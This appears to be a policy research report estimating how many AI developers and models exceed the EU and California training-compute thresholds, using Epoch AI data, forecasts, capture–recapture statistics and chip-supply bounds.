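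Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores can put the model on the wrong side of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B by hiding the model's known compute, which was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A figure from the developer may not answer the question either. Inflection AI, an American start-up, reported that training Inflection-2 took 10^25 operations. The EU's presumption applies above 10^25, and a rounded number is too imprecise to tell whether the model was slightly over or under.

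California's rule also counts compute from later training, but Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from its main compute figure. A company whose largest model is slightly below 10^26 in the database may therefore be over the threshold, so its entry should be "unknown".

### Merging names

Whoever compiles the list also has to decide which names to count as one company. A sensible rule is to combine companies under common control into one entry and keep the original names in the notes.

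The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum list Google, but METR lists Google DeepMind. DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI team in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In their 2024 data, Rahman and colleagues still listed Google and DeepMind separately among the five organisations with the most large models. They also credited each jointly developed model to all of its developers, so adding up the organisations' totals counts some models twice.

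xAI has changed more recently. METR and the European Commission use the old name, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calls the laboratory SpaceXAI and treats it as part of a larger company, SpaceX. SpaceX has also bought Cursor, the code editor made by Anysphere, as OpenAI noted in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Someone merging older lists could easily enter SpaceX, xAI, SpaceXAI and Cursor as four companies.

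At the 10^26 threshold, the evidence below supports a count of up to five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Listing Google DeepMind, xAI and Cursor separately would raise the count to eight without adding any models.

California's law groups affiliated companies together only for the revenue test. xAI's training of a large Grok model does not make Cursor a frontier developer. But if Cursor itself trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, SpaceX's revenue would make Cursor a *large* frontier developer. A count under the law could then include both xAI and Cursor if they remained separate legal entities, while a count of corporate groups would include only SpaceX.

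Sometimes a company simply changes its name. Zhipu AI, on METR's list, is the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai.

Two companies should not be counted as one developer just because one rents chips from the other. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon and Google and, since 2026, from SpaceX, but it remains a separate developer. Almost all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to their cloud partners, so a list of chip owners would miss both.

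### Frontier developers in late 2026

The four lists, plus the three Chinese companies missing from them, give 39 candidates. The table below includes 17 of them. The other 22, including Cohere, IBM and most of the EU code's smaller signatories, have no published estimate that puts a model above 10^25 FLOP. The closest is probably the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, whose Falcon-180B took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

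For the two compute columns, "certain" means a published estimate puts one of the company's models above the threshold and separate evidence about its chips or spending supports the estimate. "Probable" means the evidence suggests the company qualifies, but an ordinary error could reverse that conclusion. "Unknown" means public evidence doesn't settle the question, and a dash means nothing suggests the company qualifies. The third column adds California's revenue test, whether or not the company does business there. The last column covers any company whose best model is as capable as the world's best model was six months earlier.

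| Company | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Large frontier developer | Within six months of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| Anthropic (US) | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| SpaceX, including xAI (US) | Certain | Certain | Certain | Probable |
| Google (US) | Certain | Probable | Probable | Probable |
| Meta (US) | Certain | Probable | Probable | Probable |
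| Nvidia (US) | Certain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ByteDance (China) | Certain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Z.ai (China) | Probable | Unknown | Unknown | Probable |
| Alibaba (China) | Probable | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Huawei (China) | Probable | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral AI (France) | Probable | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | Probable | – | – | – |
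| Inflection AI (US) | Probable | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek (China) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft (US) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon (US) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Certain** | **7** | **3** | **3** | **2** |
| **Certain or probable** | **13** | **5** | **5** | **6** |
| **Including unknown** | **17** | **15** | **15** | **15** |

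The counts in the bottom row depend on how many names the compiler looks up. Adding Tencent or Xiaomi as unknown would raise them, so the ranges worth quoting are 7 to 13, 3 to 5, 3 to 5 and 2 to 6.

Most of the **above 10^25** column comes from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. A company that has trained such a model stays in the count, so the main problem with the list's age is that it misses newcomers. Alibaba is probably one, since Qwen-2.5 72B would have reached the threshold with only 27% more compute, and training runs have grown a great deal since then. Counting only companies that still train at this scale might exclude Inflection AI and Aramco.

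Microsoft and Amazon are hard to classify. According to Epoch AI, they are two of the five companies that held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But they rent much of it to others, and owning chips does not show that a company has trained a large model.

xAI is the clearest case of a developer above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and rates the estimate as high-precision. Even if the estimate were three times too high, the model would still be above the threshold.

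The financial evidence for Anthropic is strong, although the estimate of its model's training compute is weak. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the chip prices assumed in the previous section, a training run of 10^26 costs about $139 million, or 1.4% of that spending. Much of the money goes on serving customers, but it would be very surprising if none of Anthropic's training runs had reached 10^26.

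Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of them could complete 10^26 operations in about 17 days. Outside analysts had also estimated by October 2025 that an OpenAI model was above that threshold.

Google and Meta are only "probable" because Epoch AI's list has no numerical estimate above 10^26 for either. Google reached 5 × 10^25 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was at 5.2 × 10^25 while still in training, so each needed only to double its largest run to reach 10^26. ByteDance needed to quadruple its largest run, and Epoch AI's estimates of which companies use the most chips do not cover it. It may well have crossed the threshold, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

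**Large frontier developer.** The revenue test removes none of the five. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, nine times the threshold, and the other four corporate groups had more. The test could remove a smaller company, such as DeepSeek or Mistral AI, if one of them passed 10^26.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the same five companies have published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approach. These frameworks fit the classification because California requires one from every large frontier developer, though a company can also publish one voluntarily.

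**Within six months of the best.** The entries for this rule rest on Epoch AI's judgement of which models and companies are at the frontier. They don't use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and is the natural measure for this rule. OpenAI and Anthropic are the safest entries because when Epoch AI compared the speed of four frontier models in September 2026, two were OpenAI's (GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol) and two were Anthropic's (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). Google, Meta and xAI are probable entries. Epoch AI counts them among the organisations at the cutting edge of capabilities, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't point to a particular recent model.

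Z.ai's place depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, so at least one company with an open-weight model probably falls within the six-month limit. Z.ai is the best candidate, because its GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. But it trailed the best closed models on that index by six to seven months, so a rule based on cybersecurity alone would probably exclude it. With a three-month limit, the range falls from 2–6 companies to 2–5.

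### How the count has changed since 2025

People still repeat 2025 estimates that hardly any model has passed 10^26. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer from the debate over California's bill, named only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known to have trained one. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, but they expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. Brookings called the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. That claim was wrong if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is even roughly right.

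Since then, the main developers have acquired far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 209,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and more than a million a year later. A training run of 10^26 FLOP using a tenth of that capacity would have taken about 138 days at the end of 2024 and 29 days with the equivalent of a million H100s. Runs of this size, which once occupied a large share of a company's chips for months, had become fairly routine.

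Published estimates for individual models have not kept up. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates the largest at 1.3 × 10^27, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, with GPT-5.5 as another possibility. This is one person's inference, but it is plausible given the growth in chips. Anyone counting companies above 10^26 now has to rely more on evidence about chips and spending than on estimates for particular models.

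## Forecasting how many models a compute threshold will cover

A regulator that sets a compute threshold also needs to know how many models will pass it in later years. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate this number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from the world's total AI compute and divides it among models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) starts from the largest single training run and works down to smaller ones. Both count models, not developers. Both also take their historical patterns from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they may share the same errors where they agree.

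### Dividing up the world's compute

Kumar and Manning first project the total compute used for AI. They start with two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4 times from one source and 6.3 times based on past training runs. They give the lower estimate three times as much weight, which they admit is a subjective choice, and arrive at 4.1 times a year. They then assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, running experiments and other work.

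The last step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes, where "size" means the compute used to train the model. In each year from 2017 to 2023, the division roughly followed a simple rule:

share of compute used by models of size m or smaller = m^k

Here m is a fraction of the year's largest training run, and k is a number close to 1. If k is 1, models up to a tenth of the largest run's size use 10% of the year's training compute, and bigger models use the rest. The forecast also needs the largest run's share of that compute. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020 and Minerva used 15% in 2022, so Kumar and Manning draw values between 5% and 50%. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

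The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Relative thresholds give much steadier counts. The median is about 7 models a year within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) of the largest model so far, 15 within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), and 21–22 within one and a half (a factor of about 32). These medians hardly change between 2025 and 2028.

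The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the table shows cumulative totals and the relative figures cover only new releases. But the number of new models above a fixed threshold also rises each year. The medians imply roughly 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

### A small allocation by hand

Suppose developers spend 5 × 10^26 operations on training in some period, the largest run takes a fifth of this (10^26), and k is 1. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, or 4.5 × 10^26. They range from 10^25 to 10^26, and a typical one, in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, takes 3.16 × 10^25:

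(4.5 × 10^26) ÷ (3.16 × 10^25) ≈ 14 models

Models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP account for only 9% of the compute, but a typical one uses a tenth as much as one in the band above, so there are about 14 of these too. Each lower band also has about 14.

Suppose total compute grows tenfold from one period to the next, which takes about 20 months if it grows 4.1 times a year. The largest training run still uses a fifth of the total.

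| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 |
| New models, 10^25 to 10^26 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| New models, 10^26 to 10^27 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| New models, 10^27 to 10^28 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| **New models above 10^25** | **14** | **28** | **42** |
| **All models above 10^25 so far** | **14** | **42** | **84** |
| **New models within a factor of ten of the largest** | **14** | **14** | **14** |

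In each period, developers train models in a new, higher range of compute above the fixed threshold, and they keep adding models in the lower ranges above it. The total number of models covered therefore grows by more each period, although its percentage growth slows. A relative threshold covers only the models in the highest range.

The relative count depends only on the share of total compute that goes to the largest run, not on the total. About 57 models would be within a factor of ten of the largest if that share were 5%, and about six if it were 50%. Kumar and Manning draw the share from the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028, which largely explains why their medians are stable. The count varied more in their historical data, with 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A regulator that sets its threshold relative to the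 largest run should prepare for anywhere from 7 to 35 models in 2028, the forecast's 90% interval.

A steady workload is convenient, but which rule is better also depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model trained with 10^26 operations is as dangerous in 2028 as it was in 2025, a relative rule would stop covering new models of that size while they still needed oversight. A relative rule makes more sense if the danger comes mainly from a model being ahead of everyone else's defences.

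### Working down from the largest run

Epoch AI projects how much developers will spend on hardware for the largest training run, how much compute each dollar will buy, and how long the run will last. From these it calculates the compute used in the largest run, which grows by a factor of 4.6 each year in the median scenario. It then projects how many notable models will be released each year and how many of them will use compute within a factor of ten of the largest run. It distributes the models by training compute as in 2010–2024, adjusts the distribution to match the projected number near the largest run, and counts the models above the threshold.

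| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The highest figure, 528, is more an upper limit than a forecast. Epoch AI first assumed $2 trillion of hardware in the aggressive scenario, then halved that amount because the models would have needed too much electricity. Even at $1 trillion, training would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while most projections for all AI data centres are around 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI calls this "plausible but unlikely".

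The two median forecasts for the 10^26 threshold are close for the end of 2026, when Kumar and Manning expect 24 models and Epoch AI expects about 30. For the end of 2027, they expect 47 and 80 respectively. Part of the gap may come from Kumar and Manning's assumption that the share of compute going to training falls in 2027.

They also disagree about relative thresholds. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2030 is 11 new models within a factor of ten of the largest, which is fewer than Kumar and Manning expect in any year from 2025. But Epoch AI assumes this number grows by 11% a year, so a relative threshold would not keep the count completely steady.

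### The forecasts against the record

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. This is weak evidence because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Epoch AI ran a stricter test on a simplified version of its own method. With data only up to 2022, its forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by five on average across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5.

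For the 10^25 threshold, the record since then is compatible with Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch AI's list had 33 models when it stopped in mid-2025, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows roughly two new models a month during 2024. If that pace continued after May 2025, the total would be 47 at the end of 2025 and 71 at the end of 2026, close to the forecast medians of 45 and 77. Nobody has published a count for either date.

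Far fewer models are publicly estimated to exceed the 10^26 threshold than either forecast predicted. Kumar and Manning expected seven by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected about ten. Epoch AI's published estimates put only Grok-3, Grok 4 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4 above the threshold. Three models is the lowest count within Kumar and Manning's interval.

Evidence on chips and spending suggests that up to five developers have passed 10^26 FLOP. They would need about five separate training runs each to reach 24 models by the end of 2026. That is possible, but outsiders can't check it.

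The forecasts' assumptions about growth are easier to check. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This is slightly faster than the 2.25 times a year assumed by the source for Kumar and Manning's lower growth estimate. For overall growth to reach 4.1 times a year, AI work must also take up a growing share of the chips. If training compute grew only 2.5 times a year, each tenfold step in the worked example would take 30 months instead of 20.

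The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI also found that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the world total is only a loose guide to what they can train.

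### What could break the forecasts

Both forecasts assume that training runs will keep getting larger, but in 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that for most language models, pre-training, the first long run on general text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as all later training. New reinforcement learning methods then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training.

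For two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so a model that used just under three times as much would take about 6 × 10^25. That exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 but not California's of 10^26. This is probably one reason the forecasts for 10^26 look too high for 2025, while those for 10^25 look about right.

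The effect may not last. One estimate is that compute for reinforcement learning is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. California's rule counts this later training, so a model with 6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would pass the threshold if it used as much compute again for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no public estimate shows whether it used more.

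Very large pre-training runs may also take longer to arrive. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer in late 2025 that he expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 operations until 2027, because the largest developers couldn't spare the chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but that runs stop being worthwhile beyond about nine months. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027.

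Compute can also move out of training altogether. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more than half of its compute for research in 2024 and about half in 2025, when the rest went to serving users. It also estimates that only about 10% of the 2024 research compute went into the final training runs of released models. Final runs therefore used less than a tenth of OpenAI's total compute that year, far below the 40% that Kumar and Manning assume for the whole world. Their method still gives 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to the 24 on Epoch AI's list, so some other assumption probably offsets the error. A further fall in the share of compute used for final runs would still lower the count.

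The thresholds would not capture such a shift. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU's rule covers training compute but does not mention the compute a model uses when it answers. The number of covered models could therefore level off while the systems people use keep getting more capable.

Missing compute figures make it harder to check a forecast against the actual number of models. Epoch AI's database had 70 notable base models from 2023 but compute figures for only 44. If developers publish less information each year, the observed count will fall short of the forecast even when the predicted models exist.

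Counting only notable models, by contrast, lowers the count. To enter the database, a model must have set a record on a benchmark, cost more than $1 million, attracted many users or citations, or been historically important in some other way. Nearly all models near the frontier qualify, but many smaller ones don't. When Epoch AI made its forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations, and only 156 of them were notable.

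A fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier every year, so the forecasts will leave out more of the models above it. Kumar and Manning tested a rough correction that gives smaller models a larger share of compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7. It raised the median forecast for the end of 2028 from 165 to 359 models above 10^25, but only from 81 to 113 above 10^26, which will be closer to the frontier.

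The number of models covered also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI's forecast counts a base model and everything built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 count once. A regulator that treats each major version as a new model will have more models to supervise than either forecast suggests.

### From models to developers

Dividing a forecast number of models by the current average per developer does not give a meaningful forecast of the number of developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, the 165 models forecast for the end of 2028 would come from 60 developers.

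The ratio of models to developers rises over time because each developer is counted once while its models accumulate. Suppose no company enters or leaves, and each of the 12 developers releases two qualifying models a year. After three years there are 105 models, and dividing by the starting ratio gives 38 developers, although there are still 12.

The number of models per developer also varies widely around the average. OpenAI has eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five. Five other developers have two each and four have one. If OpenAI released ten more models, dividing the new total by the average would add almost four developers to the estimate, even though the actual number hadn't changed. The average also depends on the threshold. Above 10^26, the list has only two models, from two different companies, so the average there is one.

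The concentration of compute limits how many developers can train models at the largest scale. Kumar and Manning reason that if the largest run takes half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5%, at most 20 can. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all training runs together use about five times the compute of the largest, so no more than five developers could match the leader in a given year. The real number would be lower because smaller models also use some of the compute.

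The number of developers above a *fixed* threshold can grow much more. Epoch AI expects the compute that a dollar buys to grow by about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $139 million in 2025 would cost about $37 million in 2030. Many more companies could afford that, while the largest run in 2030 would need a $200 billion cluster. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work. Such a forecast would have to estimate directly how many companies can pay for a run of a given size and have a reason to do it.

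## Estimating the developers and models that no public list shows

Forecasts of model numbers and lists of known developers both start from announced models. A developer missing from both may be secret, or it may have released nothing yet, published too few details or been overlooked.

### Who can be missing

A company can raise money and train models for years before its first release. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, raised $1 billion that September without a product. At the chip prices assumed earlier, $1 billion would pay for seven training runs of 10^26 operations. This is a good reason to list the company as "unknown", though it doesn't show that the company has trained such a model.

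Known companies also have **models that only their own staff use**. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, used it internally, and announced it in March 2023. It was the first known model above the EU's threshold. Anyone who counted models above that threshold during those seven months would have found none, although at least one existed.

Nobody knows how long a company could keep a much more powerful model to itself. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a company whose AI systems automate its research and improve very quickly. It lists common objections to the idea that this could stay secret, including that the company might need customers' interactions to train its models, that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and that leaks become more likely as more people know. These objections concern a hypothetical case and are weaker for an ordinary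 unreleased model, which a company may hold back for a few months just to test it.

The public evidence on **state and military programmes** is mostly about data centres. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, identifies 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. At least 88 of them have documented ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. The report also describes Chinese developers offering AI products for unmanned systems and command platforms. None of this shows that the Chinese military has trained its own frontier model. The best-documented state-backed models are public ones, such as Falcon-180B from Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute.

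Other companies are well known but don't disclose their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that its author knows little about the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier work, which could be large given the companies' size. Because these companies are already known, an estimate of missing companies should not count them again.

**Groups that retrain open models** are probably the most numerous. In August 2024, Nous Research, a small American company, released Hermes 3, whose largest version was a retrained Llama 3.1-405B. Training that version took more than 3.8 × 10^25 operations in total, nearly all of them in Meta's original run. Under the EU's one-third test, Nous would have needed to add about 1.3 × 10^25 operations to become the provider of the modified model. Hermes 3 is easy to find because Nous published it, but a group that retrains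 an open model for its own use leaves at most a record of a download.

### DeepSeek before January 2025

DeepSeek had been publishing its work for more than a year before it became widely known, though people often cite it as a developer that came from nowhere. The company grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023 and released its first models that November. In May 2024 it charged so little for DeepSeek-V2 that larger Chinese companies cut their prices. It published DeepSeek-V3, with a detailed technical report, in late December 2024.

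DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, its app was at the top of Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Many investors evidently knew little about DeepSeek, although specialists in Chinese AI already knew it well.

A perfect list of models above 10^25 operations would still have left DeepSeek out. According to the technical report, V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

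6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold. The compute rule therefore excluded DeepSeek, and a more thorough search would not have changed the result. A rule based on measured capability could have included it, because V3's benchmark scores were public. Someone who compiles a list by compute should also keep a watch list of developers whose models score well for their size.

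### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second sample. If the second sample contains two-thirds of the marked fish, it probably contains about two-thirds of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, also works in principle on overlapping lists of people or organisations.

Suppose one list names 12 frontier developers, another names 10, and eight names are on both. Together they name 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 developers. The second list has eight of the 12 names on the first, or two-thirds. If it also has two-thirds of all developers, its 10 names imply a total of 15. The statistician Douglas Chapman devised a version of this calculation that is more reliable for small numbers:

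(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) ÷ (8 + 1) − 1 ≈ 14.9

The estimate is again about 15, so one developer seems to be missing from the lists. The standard error is about 1.2, which puts the top of a 95% interval at about 17.

This precision is misleading because the formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every developer is equally easy to find. Everyone who compiles a list will include OpenAI and Google. To find less famous companies, they tend to search the same leaderboards and read each other's lists.

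Suppose the eight shared names are all famous firms that no compiler would miss. They reveal nothing about how well the lists cover obscure firms, so the calculation should set them aside. The first list then has four names, the second has two, and they have none in common:

(4 + 1) × (2 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) − 1 = 14

Adding back the eight famous firms brings the estimated total to 22, including eight developers that are on neither list. The standard error is now almost eight. The same two lists can therefore produce an estimate of one missing developer or eight, depending on the assumption used, and nothing in the lists shows which assumption is right.

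Now suppose five more companies train large models without announcing anything. Neither list changes, so Chapman's formula still gives 15, as it would if there were fifty such companies. Capture–recapture can only estimate how many developers the compilers could have found but happened to miss.

Real lists can also describe different populations, which makes the estimate unreliable. Epoch AI's list of developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations and METR's list of companies with safety frameworks have 12 names each and six in common, for which Chapman's formula gives 23. But Cohere is on METR's list because it has a framework, and more searching would not put it on Epoch AI's list unless it had trained a much larger model.

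Mistakes in matching names also change the estimate. If the compiler in the first example failed to notice that Zhipu AI and Z.ai are the same company, the overlap would fall from eight to seven and the estimate would rise from 15 to 17.

### Bounding by compute

The world's supply of AI chips limits how many large training runs can happen at once. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it sustains the 4 × 10^14 assumed in earlier examples, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million H100-days, or 32,000 chips for 90 days.

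Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI also estimates how many the largest American developers were using:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
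| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |

An earlier and rougher estimate puts xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. The five developers together used about 6.2 million, which leaves roughly 10 million for everyone else:

10 million ÷ 32,000 ≈ 310 training runs of 10^26 operations at once

About five developers are known at that scale, so this ceiling excludes very little. The inputs are also uncertain. If chips take six months to install, only about 12 million were running and the ceiling falls to 180 runs. If every chip sold was running, it rises to 430. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so training in that format could nearly double any of these ceilings.

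Estimates of Google's and Meta's shares involve much guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but some of that compute runs DeepMind's models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of Google's running chips.

Very few of the 10 million chips are likely to be training secret frontier models. Meta alone used about 0.8 million for its core business, which includes recommending posts and advertisements. Other chips generate images and video, or run open-weight models for customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so the 10 million also includes the chips of well-known Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The ceiling is also a count of training runs, and a single company could account for many of them.

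### Tightening the bound

The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, so 32,000 chips scattered across hundreds of buildings are much less useful than 32,000 in one place. A tighter bound would count only clusters large enough for such a run.

Power capacity gives a rough idea of how many data centres could run 32,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 32,000 need about 42 megawatts. It cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Fewer will reach 42 megawatts, and many of those contain ordinary servers rather than AI chips.

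A developer that trains for longer needs fewer chips and less power. A training run of 10^26 operations spread over 270 days, about the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, takes only 10,700 chips and 14 megawatts. Training methods that need less communication between sites would loosen the limit further.

The requirements grow in proportion to the size of the run. The table assumes 90 days of training and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

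| Training run | Chips | Power | Rental cost | Runs that 10 million chips could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4 MW | $14 million | 3,100 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 42 MW | $139 million | 310 |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 420 MW | $1.4 billion | 31 |

Cost probably rules out more candidates than hardware does. Thousands of companies could spend $14 million on a training run. Far fewer can spend $139 million, and those that do usually have investors or published accounts. So few could spend $1.4 billion that someone compiling a list could check each plausible candidate individually.

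**Chip ownership data** reduce the number of chips that could belong to an unknown developer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are attributable to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips could still support about 31 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each, a tenth of the earlier ceiling.

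But ownership data miss developers that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A large part of this compute comes from chips that Chinese users access remotely through cloud services, so a survey of data centres in China would miss some of the country's training capacity.

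Sales records can also list the wrong owner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be enough for 20 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each, if the chips were in large enough clusters. Smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so the real number of runs is likely to be much lower.

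### Would outsiders notice a large undeclared project?

Most research on this question is about a hypothetical international agreement to limit AI training. Members would declare their chips, and inspectors would look for undeclared ones. No such agreement exists, so an unlisted developer today usually has nothing to hide and may rent its chips from a cloud company. The research still helps in judging how large a data centre outsiders could overlook.

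Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, conclude that finding undeclared chips is the part of such an agreement most likely to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out in satellite images. Joshua Clymer found that his image classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but the result makes sense because smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings.

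Sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs 32,000 chips, so whether outsiders would notice it depends on how hard the developer tries to hide it. A run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, needs only 3,200 chips, so satellites are little help in finding developers that have only just passed it.

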